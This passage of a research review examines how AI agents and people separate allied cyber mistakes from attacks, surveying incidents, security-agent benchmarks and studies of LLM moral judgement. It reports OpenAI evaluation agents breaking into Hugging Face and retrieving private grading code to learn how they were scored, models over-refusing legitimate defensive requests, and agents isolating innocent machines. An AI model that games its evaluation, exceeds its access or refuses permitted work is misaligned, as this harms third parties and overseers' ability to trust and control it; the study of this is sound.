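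Lord's word "unauthorized" also raises a problem for any system that checks permissions. The testers had a client who wanted security tests, but they lacked permission from the DNC and its suppliers, including NGP VAN, the private company that owned the real login system. In an alliance, a national commander might likewise approve an exercise that the multinational headquarters does not know about and may regard as an intrusion. Software that checks for authorisation therefore has to know whose approval counts for which system.

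DigiDems emphasised afterwards that all the security systems had worked. The testers had an interest in saying so, but it was largely true. The defenders noticed a convincing fake login page, and the main harms were the investigators' lost time and an awkward public correction. Waiting to ask every state party would have been hard to justify if the page had been a real attack collecting passwords. But the DNC could have had the page blocked at once and delayed the public announcement until it had asked them.

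### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack. It said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from end to end, but the company did not know who was responsible. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

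PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises OpenAI's account of how the two companies separately found the same incident. OpenAI's security team discovered unusual activity by its models. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its systems. The two teams then got in touch. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done on its network, and OpenAI knew that the agents were its own and what task it had given them.

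Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", and that the company promised to support a joint investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. By then Hugging Face had made a complaint to law enforcement, and The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw it.

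Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Much the same defence would have made sense if the agents had belonged to a criminal gang. Retaliation would have required knowing who was responsible, and between states the law may also require notice before countermeasures. The company's disclosure sensibly described the intruder as an AI agent without guessing who owned it.

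The agents' behaviour showed that the intruder was software capable of carrying an attack through many steps, but it revealed little about the owner's motive. A thief, a hostile state or a company whose experiment had got out of control could have deployed such software. Knowing that an AI did it also narrowed the list of suspects less than it might have a few years earlier, because capable agents were widely available by 2026.

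Once OpenAI had come forward, investigators could distinguish the company's purpose, which was to measure its models' abilities, from the agents' aims. OpenAI first said that the agents had been looking for a solution to the evaluation problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a somewhat different conclusion in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

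Either motive would have led to the same break-in at Hugging Face, but the difference matters for predicting what the agents would do next. An agent that only wants answers may stop when it has them, while one that wants to know how it is scored has a reason to look for the grading system. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of a further episode that resembles the second case. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

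METR could examine the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, which gave it better evidence of purpose than network logs usually provide, although it still said only what the motive seemed to be. A friendly owner can share its agents' reasoning after an accident, but an enemy would have no reason to and might fake it if asked.

A phone call may also be less useful when an AI agent makes the ally's mistake. Mimlitz knew that he had logged in, and DigiDems knew that it had built a fake page. A company may not know that its agents have left their test environment, so its staff could honestly deny any involvement. In the earlier example, allies confirmed 90% of the incidents they had caused. If they could confirm only half, the chance that an unconfirmed incident was friendly would rise from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The person answering the phone would need to ask colleagues and also check what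 the organisation's agents had been doing.

OpenAI had some warning that its agents could behave unexpectedly. According to the technical report it later published, agents used an internal software system to communicate with one another in May and compromised the same system in early July, which led to an outage. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. That allegation concerns carelessness rather than malice, so it does not conflict with Delangue's statement.

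### The limits of case reports

Four incidents are too few to show how often people or machines make such mistakes, and they became public in unusual ways. A newspaper revealed the attack on the forum two years later, a blogger publicised the Illinois report, and the DNC and Hugging Face made their own announcements. Published cases leave out the suspicious logins that defenders clear up with one phone call, which makes defenders look worse than they are. They also leave out friendly mistakes that are still taken for enemy attacks, which has the opposite effect.

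These incidents are also in this section because a friendly party was involved, so they are not evidence that defenders should usually suspect a friend. Suppose defenders investigate 1,000 serious incidents, of which 950 turn out to be hostile and 50 friendly, and journalists write only about 20 of the friendly ones because those are surprising. Every incident the journalists reported would be friendly, although 95% of those investigated were hostile. Their reports would also include no intruder whom defenders had wrongly excused as a careless colleague, so they could not show the harm a lenient policy can do.

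Three of the four cases are civilian. The investigators in Illinois had days to find out what had happened, and no military operation depended on the water pump. The duty officer at 02:10 might have minutes, with fuel deliveries at stake. The military case is the only one in which the defenders are known to have attacked someone else's systems, but they did so in a planned operation, not in response to a sudden alarm. None of the four cases involves a night watch deciding, while under attack, whether to cut off an ally.

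Such cases may exist in secret files, since a disrupted server is easier to hide than a crashed aircraft. When US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, people died and the deaths had to be explained. An ally whose server fails for an hour may never learn that another ally caused it. If armed forces keep private records of these incidents, they could use them to measure how often their staff misjudge an ally, but outsiders could not.

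Anyone studying the intrusion in July 2026 would have relied mainly on the account of its victim, Hugging Face. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI, which knew most about the agents, had offered only seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's technical report later added a good deal.

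Many of the people who explained these incidents also had something to defend. Mimlitz had reason to say that a call would have settled everything, and DigiDems had reason to stress that the alarm worked. The CIA was defending its forum when it said that closing the site had only driven the extremists elsewhere. Their claims are plausible, and the FBI's conclusion supports Mimlitz's, but the reports cannot show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Hindsight adds to the problem, because calling Mimlitz seems obvious once a reader knows about the holiday. At the time, the investigators had a failed pump, a Russian address and, quite possibly, other leads that came to nothing and went unreported.

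The first three cases show that a human decision-maker does not always supply the missing context. In Illinois the investigators had the account holder's name, and at the DNC people in the same political party had the answer. The officials who attacked the forum had heard the CIA's objections and still did not foresee, or did not prevent, the damage to 300 other servers. No AI system faced the same evidence at the time. To find out whether one would have done better, researchers would have to give people and machines the same incidents, including genuine attacks, and count the mistakes of both.

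## Tests of intrusion detectors and AI defence agents

Since 2025 several research teams have run parts of this comparison, mostly on machines alone. They have measured how well AI systems separate attacks from harmless activity and how much damage their responses cause. None of the tests described here includes an ally who has made a mistake and can be asked about it.

Complaints about false positives are much older than these tests. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's 2022 study of security analysts' views is titled *99% False Positives*, a figure that reflects analysts' experience rather than a measured rate. Often the detector has done what it was built to do. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate on that network. Trained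 classifiers also become less reliable when the network they protect differs from the data they learned from, a problem that *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) lists among the field's lasting ones.

### Investigating an alarm

Triage is deciding whether to close an alarm or pass it on for deeper investigation. Some well-known security benchmarks for language models don't test this. CyberSOCEval consists largely of multiple-choice questions, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), so a model doesn't have to find the evidence in raw logs.

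*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires models to investigate attacks by searching through logs. It simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and gave models 57 tables of logs and 589 questions, with partial credit for getting part of the way to an answer. In the version published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293, so results for old models are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. But every question starts from an alarm already known to belong to an attack, so a model could get full marks without ever considering that a colleague might have caused the alarm.

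*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a more direct test. GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alarms from one public dataset into attacks and false positives, and 34 of 35 from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 31 of the 35 right. The smaller set contained only five attacks, and each model missed one of them. Each alarm came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the models did not have to find it themselves.

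In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published a test that replays four days of recorded network activity and presents 1,247 alarms one at a time, 225 of which came from an attack. The model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, had to find its own evidence and could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alarm. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, from a single quick pass to several investigations with a majority vote. The model closed 40.4% of the attack alarms under the best method and 70.2% under the worst.

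Much of the error came from searches that found nothing. In one method, where each result guides the next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing, just as a missing notice from an ally may only mean that nobody sent it.

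Asking the model to check its own conclusions made it less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among an investigator, a critic and a judge, each a separate agent. The investigator gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The critic challenges that conclusion without seeing the investigator's private reasoning, and the judge makes the decision. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alarm than to escalate it. Using the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alarms (3.1%) and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alarm took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At that rate, the 1,010 daily alarms in the earlier example would take less than four hours and cost about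 $110.

The debate between agents may explain less of this improvement than it seems to. On a smaller set of 300 alarms, the investigator alone did almost as well as the full system, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The attacks were also easy to tell apart from normal work. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no harmless alarms in the sample. Escalating only those two kinds of alarm would have caught 98% of the attack alarms with no false positives. The agents did not have this information, and the shortcut would fail on most other networks. Still, a high score on noisy web scanning is weak evidence that an agent would detect harmful actions taken through a valid account. AIDA also did well on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alarms and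 raised two false positives.

Three attack alarms were closer to the duty officer's problem, because each had a log line identical to one from harmless activity except for the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but misses are to be expected when the logs barely differ between an attack and harmless activity. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agents change records, account roles and lists of approved maintenance, though they did not test this.

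### Harmless activity with an explanation to find

Amazon Web Services has tested its own agent on a richer set of harmless cases. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 test cases based on 129 patterns from past security incidents. Of these, 475 are attacks and 319 are false positives. The harmless cases include administrators whose legitimate work resembles an attack and partner organisations using their authorised access, who are the closest equivalent to allies in any of these tests.

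In results published in April 2026, the agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, though the breakdown by type of attack implies that the second figure was about 69%. So it treated at least a quarter of the harmless activity as hostile. That might be tolerable if a person then checks the agent's decisions, but an agent that closed allied links on the same basis would cause considerable disruption.

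Human analysts may do no better than the agent. According to Begimher and colleagues, experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false positives. These figures come from operational records rather than the 794 cases used to test the agent, and the analysts were working under time pressure. The comparison therefore suggests that the agent is competitive but can't show which would do better on a given incident.

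The engineers also built every harmless case so that an investigation would turn up clear evidence of benign intent. This makes the scoring fair, but it tests only whether an agent can find an explanation that exists in the records. The duty officer may be facing a typing error that nobody has recorded.

### Responding to the wrong machine

An agent can identify an attack correctly and still respond badly. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker used stolen credentials to move through a network. The models could read logs and emails, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts. The results date from January 2026.

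| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Share of its active incidents that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against innocent machines or accounts. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it usually investigated for longer before acting. That advantage looks smaller in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Sonnet 4.5 made at least one wrong move in 72% of the incidents where it acted, about the same as DeepSeek 3.2. It avoided mistakes largely by doing nothing in more than a third of the incidents, even though every incident was a real attack.

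The set-up may have encouraged overreaction. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, and the attacker had planted messages to mislead the model. No people took the same test, and a tired officer might have done just as badly.

### Ordinary users on the network

Many tests of automated defence include no ordinary users. Researchers often work only in simulators, such as those built for the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in autonomous network defence. They also commonly test a defender on the same network it was trained on.

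Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran the contest on a more realistic network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker worked through the network for two hours. Simulated staff sent emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator occasionally used remote-access tools to run commands on other machines. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and it was penalised for every machine that was compromised or unavailable.

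One automated defender followed a fixed rule that responded to every suspicious sign. Two others had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one of these had trained with some false and missing alarms. None of them was a language model. Five people with experience of reading logs also acted as defenders. The table gives the average cost with users present, so lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
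|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, clean training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with false alarms in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker with one target, every automated defender did worse than no defender at all. The attacker compromised few valuable machines, while the defenders kept shutting down uncompromised ones. Users made this much worse, and the best automated defender's average cost was about 80% higher with them (5,812) than without them (3,214). Training with false alarms clearly helped, but the automated defenders still did worse than people.

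This is evidence of a human advantage, since people and machines faced the same attackers and costs, but it is thin because only three people faced one attacker and two faced the other. The people could also read the full log display, whereas the software received a summary that reduced events to a list of possible attack steps. A language-model agent could read the full logs too, so the human lead may not hold against such an agent.

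Two accidents during set-up looked more like the trouble allies cause each other. The simulated users could originally switch machines on, and they kept restarting ones the defender had just shut down until the researchers removed that ability. The first version of the command for isolating a machine also stopped it from sending alarms, so the defender could not see what happened there next.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, explain why ordinary traffic can be mistaken for an attack. A hijacked machine often contacts its controller at regular intervals, but update services, monitoring tools, remote-management software and antivirus programs also make regular connections. A large outgoing transfer may be theft from one computer and a scheduled backup from another. The researchers therefore give each agent a file of local facts, such as which services the network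 allows and what each machine is for.

In one of their runs, a single address received both the defenders' own monitoring data and messages from the attacker's program. The program ran under the name splunkd, the same name as a process in a widely used monitoring product. GPT-5.2 blocked only the connection the attacker was using. A simple rule that blocked the whole address would have cut off the monitoring data too.

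In a paper published in September 2026, Barbieri and colleagues report 18 runs of one attack scenario. Agents blocked the attacker in 13 of them, between 26 and 76 seconds after the runtime first prompted the model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five of six and GPT-4o-mini in two of six. In four of the failures, the model did not write its final report in the required format, so the software did not act on it. In the fifth, the model decided that the evidence did not confirm an attack. The attacker went on to infect seven machines and steal four files in each failed run.

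The strict format is a sensible safeguard against vague or invented instructions, but it let real attacks through. Every block hit the right target. However, every run contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate. An agent that would also block a harmless update server when there was no attack would have earned the same score.

### Extra checks and escalation to a person

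Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent hasty responses by building checks into the system. Their framework, from April 2026, learns from past data which events tend to cause which others. It uses this to fix the order of permitted steps, so that the system must gather certain evidence before it can isolate a machine. Two decision-making programs then assess each step. One is rewarded for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify. If their assessments differ too much, or a score for the quality of the explanation falls too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

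The researchers tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from connected devices in a laboratory. It caught 96.1% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other classifiers. It flagged 21.2% of harmless records without the cautious program and 59.4% without the causal model, both higher than the rates for the other classifiers. The checks clearly matter within this design, but the experiment does not show whether adding them to an ordinary classifier would help as much.

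The system also achieved a precision of 99.7%, so almost all its alarms were real. The published rates together imply that about six in seven test records were attacks, which is an unusually high share. Precision would be far lower on a network where attacks are rare.

Escalation to a person is the part of the design most relevant to the headquarters, and the least tested. No human reviewers took part, so the results cannot show whether a person would have decided better or how long they would have taken. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents are less autonomous than offensive ones, because their designers often require human approval.

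### Where the allies are missing

All these tests used recorded, simulated or purpose-built networks rather than live ones, and left out most of what makes the duty officer's decision hard.

| Test | Allied or partner activity | Honest mistake | Someone to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Begimher and colleagues | Access by partner organisations | Misconfigured systems, but "mistake" is not a possible answer | No |
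| Barnes | No | No | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues | No, only the network's own users | Only by accident, during set-up | No |
| Barbieri and colleagues | No, only the network's own monitoring | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Planned, but nobody took part |

Part of the problem is that when the only possible labels are "attack" and "harmless", an ally's error that stops a fuel server fits neither. Closing the alarm would be wrong because the error does harm, but so would treating it as an attack. The high scores are therefore very weak evidence that agents can recognise an ally's mistake, though they are good evidence that agents can investigate alarms.

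### A test with matched incidents

A better test would use incidents that look identical at first and differ only in their cause. Testers could build four versions of the fuel-server incident, one for each explanation given at the start: a forged login record, a stolen allied account, a mistyped address and an agreed shutdown that nobody mentioned to the watch. The screen would show the same account, commands and failure in all four. Begimher and colleagues did something similar when one of their source incidents turned out to be harmless. They replayed real attack actions in the same setting to create a hostile version.

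Officers, AI agents, and officers working with agents would all take the test with different amounts of help.

| Condition | What the participant can use |
|---|---|
| Logs only | The identical traces |
| Registers | The traces, plus change orders, duty rosters and lists of planned tests |
| People | All of that, plus an allied liaison officer who can be telephoned |
| Deception | The same sources, but in the hostile versions the intruder has forged a work order or taken over the ally's mailbox |

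The logs-only condition would also check the test itself. When four equally common causes leave identical traces, nobody can name the right one more than 25% of the time except by luck. If an agent scored 60%, the testers would know they had accidentally left a clue in the logs.

Testers could measure judgement about responses by comparing how often a participant closes the allied link in the hostile versions and in the friendly ones. If an agent with only the logs closes it in 80% of both, the difference is zero and the agent is not distinguishing between them. If access to the registers changes the figures to 85% and 25%, the difference is 60 percentage points. An agent that always or never closes the link would score zero, so this measure avoids rewarding a model merely for rarely closing the link, which is a risk with the *OpenSec* figures.

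Testers should score the stated cause and the response separately, because a participant might correctly blame a careless technician and then disconnect the whole allied army. They would also need to count the harm done, much as Nyberg and colleagues do, and make actions take time. A phone call, for example, should take several minutes, during which any intruder moves on to the next server.

The liaison officers in the test must also be realistic. Some should not know the answer, some should give a wrong one in good faith, and some should refuse to discuss a secret operation. If they always replied promptly and truthfully, the test would greatly exaggerate the value of asking them. Participants should also see these incidents among many ordinary alarms, or they will learn to expect an innocent ally half the time.

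To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a participant group would need to handle about 300 independent incidents without a mistake. Slight variations on one story would count for less because they are not independent. Agents could work through 300 incidents quickly. At half an hour per incident, people would need 150 hours, which 30 officers could cover in five hours each.

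## Tests of language models on accidents, intent and crises

Psychologists have long used a written version of the matched-incident test. They give people short stories that differ only in what a character meant to do or what happened as a result, and ask how much blame the character deserves. Researchers now give language models similar stories. Others have examined how models treat defenders who say they are authorised, and how they interpret each other's accidents in a simulated crisis.

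### The same harm with and without intent

The usual design has four versions of one story. With the fuel server, they would be:

| | Fuel requests fail | Nothing fails, because the server was a spare |
|---|---|---|
| The technician meant to shut down a test machine | Accidental harm | Harmless act |
| The technician meant to stop the fuel requests | Deliberate harm | Failed attempt |

Comparing answers down a column shows how much a respondent cares about intention, because the damage stays the same, while comparing them along a row shows how much the respondent cares about the outcome, which here is a matter of luck. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* describes a similar experiment on people. The participants found accidental harm more acceptable than deliberate harm, but they still judged whoever caused the outcome more harshly when it was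 bad.

Human verdicts are therefore an awkward standard for machines, because a model that matched them perfectly would share people's hindsight bias. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 people. A harmful outcome made participants think the harm had been more probable all along, which led them to blame the person who caused it more. The technician who typed the wrong address would look more careless if a convoy ran out of fuel than if nobody noticed the failure, even though the mistake was the same.

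*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame to 32 models. Some of the stories in these questions vary five facts about each character: whether they acted deliberately, whether they acted freely, whether they knew or should have known what would happen, whether they could have prevented it, and whether they had a duty to. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The general does not know this, but the platoon leader does and orders a strike on that building anyway. The model has to rate the responsibility and the blame of three people on a scale from "no" to "high": the general, the platoon leader, and a soldier who also knew about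 the workers.

The models partly agreed with human judgements, and larger models agreed more. Yu and colleagues could also read some of the five facts from the models' internal activity. When they altered that activity to strengthen or weaken the representation of one of these facts, the verdicts shifted as psychological theory predicts. This is reasonably good evidence that the models base their verdicts on intention and knowledge as well as the damage.

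Two psychology experts provided the human judgements and agreed 86.8% of the time. The researchers dropped the questions on which the experts disagreed, so the models' shortfall was on the clearer cases. The benchmark doesn't cover cases that divide experts, which could easily include a mistake that an ally has only partly explained.

### Ignorance and carelessness

Some models seem to excuse ignorance more readily than people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, in 19 configurations, on stories about patients whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have damaged their kidneys. On a five-point scale, the models rated the patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But when a story said the patient had not known about the health risks, the models lowered their responsibility ratings more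 than people did. If that carries over to military cyber decisions, a model would assign less blame than a human officer would to an allied technician who was working from an out-of-date list of addresses.

Hosseini and colleagues then asked who should receive a scarce kidney. Most people gave it to the less blameworthy patient, while the models usually chose at random, giving as their reason that it would be unfair to decide by past behaviour. When the models reasoned for longer, their judgements of responsibility moved closer to people's, but their decisions, if anything, moved further away. A model's judgement of blame is therefore a poor guide to what it will do next. This may not be a bad thing at the headquarters, where the case for suspending an account depends on the danger, not on whether anyone deserves it.

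Negligence is harder to test because it depends on what a reasonable person would have done. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeats a study by the law professor Christopher Jaeger with language models instead of people. In its four accident stories, the models' judgements of negligence depended more on whether others usually took a precaution than on its cost. By that standard, an army that skipped a check on its commands would look less negligent if other armies skipped it too.

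Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be, or how many data breaches a technology company can reasonably have in a year. About half of the people gave an ideal number instead. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less and tended to favour governments and companies. A headquarters that asked five models whether an ally had been careless might therefore get something closer to one opinion than five. Older models also gave answers that varied little. When Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reran eight human experiments on models of the GPT-4 generation, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly for this reason.

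People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, a bias psychologists call the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports the same bias in every fine-tuned model it covers, and a weaker one before fine-tuning. This bias could hurt an ally. If the ally runs a large backup knowing that it may slow a shared link, a model might call the slowdown deliberate simply because it did damage.

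### Charitable readings of motive

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how language models and people judged the choices and motives of a doctor in a story. The doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models broadly agreed with two groups of people, 867 in all, about which choices reflected well on the doctor. But on a six-point scale, the models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. People suspected more hostility when the doctor reported the colleague, while the models' ratings showed no consistent change.

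Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found it in four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, although the difference from people was sometimes slight. They also gave a similar story about an insurance employee to Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, and let it explain the employee's behaviour in its own words. The table shows how often the answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the employee's colleagues.

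| Who answered, and what the story said | Answers that mentioned hostility |
|---|---|
| People, original story | 8.5–16.3% |
| Gemma, original story | 0–1% |
| Gemma, with an irrelevant extra sentence | 0–7% |
| Gemma, with a sentence giving the employee a grudge | 55–93% |

Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity to check whether the model detected malice that its ratings did not reflect. They found no sign of this, and little internal trace of a hostile motive until the story gave a reason for one.

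At the headquarters, a model like this would probably give the benefit of the doubt to a careless ally, and also to an intruder using the ally's account. An enemy trying to divide the two armies could also plant an email about a quarrel between them, which might lead the model to see malice in an honest mistake. Both are guesses from stories about whistleblowers, whom many readers admire, and Gemma did not judge everyone favourably. It rated a doctor who stayed silent below the human average on every motive, good or bad.

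### How wording changes the verdict

A model judging accidents should respond to changes in the facts and ignore changes in phrasing. Models have failed at both. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes small edits that reversed the meaning of a story. People rated campaigning to release rightly convicted prisoners as much worse than campaigning to release wrongly convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two the same. A similarly small detail may change the meaning of an incident report, such as whether a shutdown was scheduled or unscheduled. The models tested included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the best models.

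Changes to a prompt that should not affect a language model's moral judgement sometimes do. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice. In the kidney stories, models were much less likely to describe a patient as "at fault" than as "responsible", but the choice of term made no comparable difference to people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that wording also affects people, but less.

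*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on personal disputes from an internet forum. When the researchers altered the story, verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one person. This matters for allied mistakes because two staffs may share the blame for a shutdown that nobody mentioned to the watch. The models also judged narrators less favourably when they criticised themselves, and more sceptically when they justified themselves. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar result from 432,000 decisions by 20 models acting as jurors, in which defendants' emotional statements could count against them. An allied officer who apologised at length might therefore be judged more harshly than one who sent only a change order.

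The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which tested models on noticing facts rather than reaching verdicts. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of a case, with and without irrelevant material as a distraction. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Models may therefore be fairly dependable at spotting that a technician had the wrong address, but less dependable at deciding what follows from that. If so, a headquarters would do better to ask a model for the facts that bear on an incident than for a one-word verdict.

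### What a story gives away

All these tests give the model the facts it needs. A story can state that the technician meant to shut down a test machine, which is what the duty officer is trying to find out. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises tests that point out the morally relevant features in advance, because they may make models look more competent than they are. It mixes those features with irrelevant details, which makes the task more realistic. But the text still contains them, so the model doesn't have to decide which calendar to open or whether a reassuring email is genuine.

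A model could be good at judging an incident but bad at finding the facts about it. In the alarm tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrongly dismissed nearly every attack alarm when its searches came back empty. It might well have judged the same incidents correctly if it had been given a written account of them.

Neither skill makes a model accountable for the decision. In the benchmarks, models assign responsibility to generals, patients and doctors, but a perfect score on the artillery story would not show who must explain a closed link to an ally.

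### Defenders who say they are authorised

Recognising an ally depends partly on deciding whom to believe. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, responded to 2,390 legitimate requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers searched the replies for phrases typical of a refusal and counted deflections and answers too vague to be useful.

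| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| With both attack words and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how closely a request resembles an attack rather than to what the person intends.

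The most surprising finding, about authorisation, is based on few cases. Judging from the percentages, only about 133 of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorisation, and about 29 of those were refused. Only about 10 requests combined authorisation with attack words, so the 50% refusal rate for that group represents about five refusals.

Students may also have been more likely to mention their authority when they knew that a request sounded bad. To test this, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That supports their explanation, but models don't always give the same answer twice, so if the researchers resubmitted only refused requests, some would probably have been accepted without any rewriting. A better test would add and remove the statement at random across all the requests.

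The models had some reason to be suspicious. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", and attackers use such claims to talk models out of their safeguards. If attackers make the claim more often than defenders do, it is evidence against the person making it. The competition data can't show whether they do, because they contain no requests from attackers. But the models had no way to check the claim, and a person with no other information might be just as wary.

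The remedy is to establish a user's authority through something an intruder cannot simply type. The headquarters could record each user's role in its own access system and pass that record to the model separately from the user's messages. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in real security work is already explicit and open to audit, and want models to take account of it. Tests of the 2024 models cannot show whether the models of late 2026 do this better.

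Refusals could do more harm when an agent works alone. A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the job by hand. But an agent that fails to recognise it is working for the defenders, and so declines to examine a malicious file during an incident, may leave the server exposed and, as Campbell and colleagues warn, report that it has finished.

### Accidents in simulated crises

Crisis simulations resemble the headquarters' problem more closely, because the players have to interpret each other's actions. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models escalated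 at first, in no predictable pattern. None of the three starting scenarios involved an accident by an ally.

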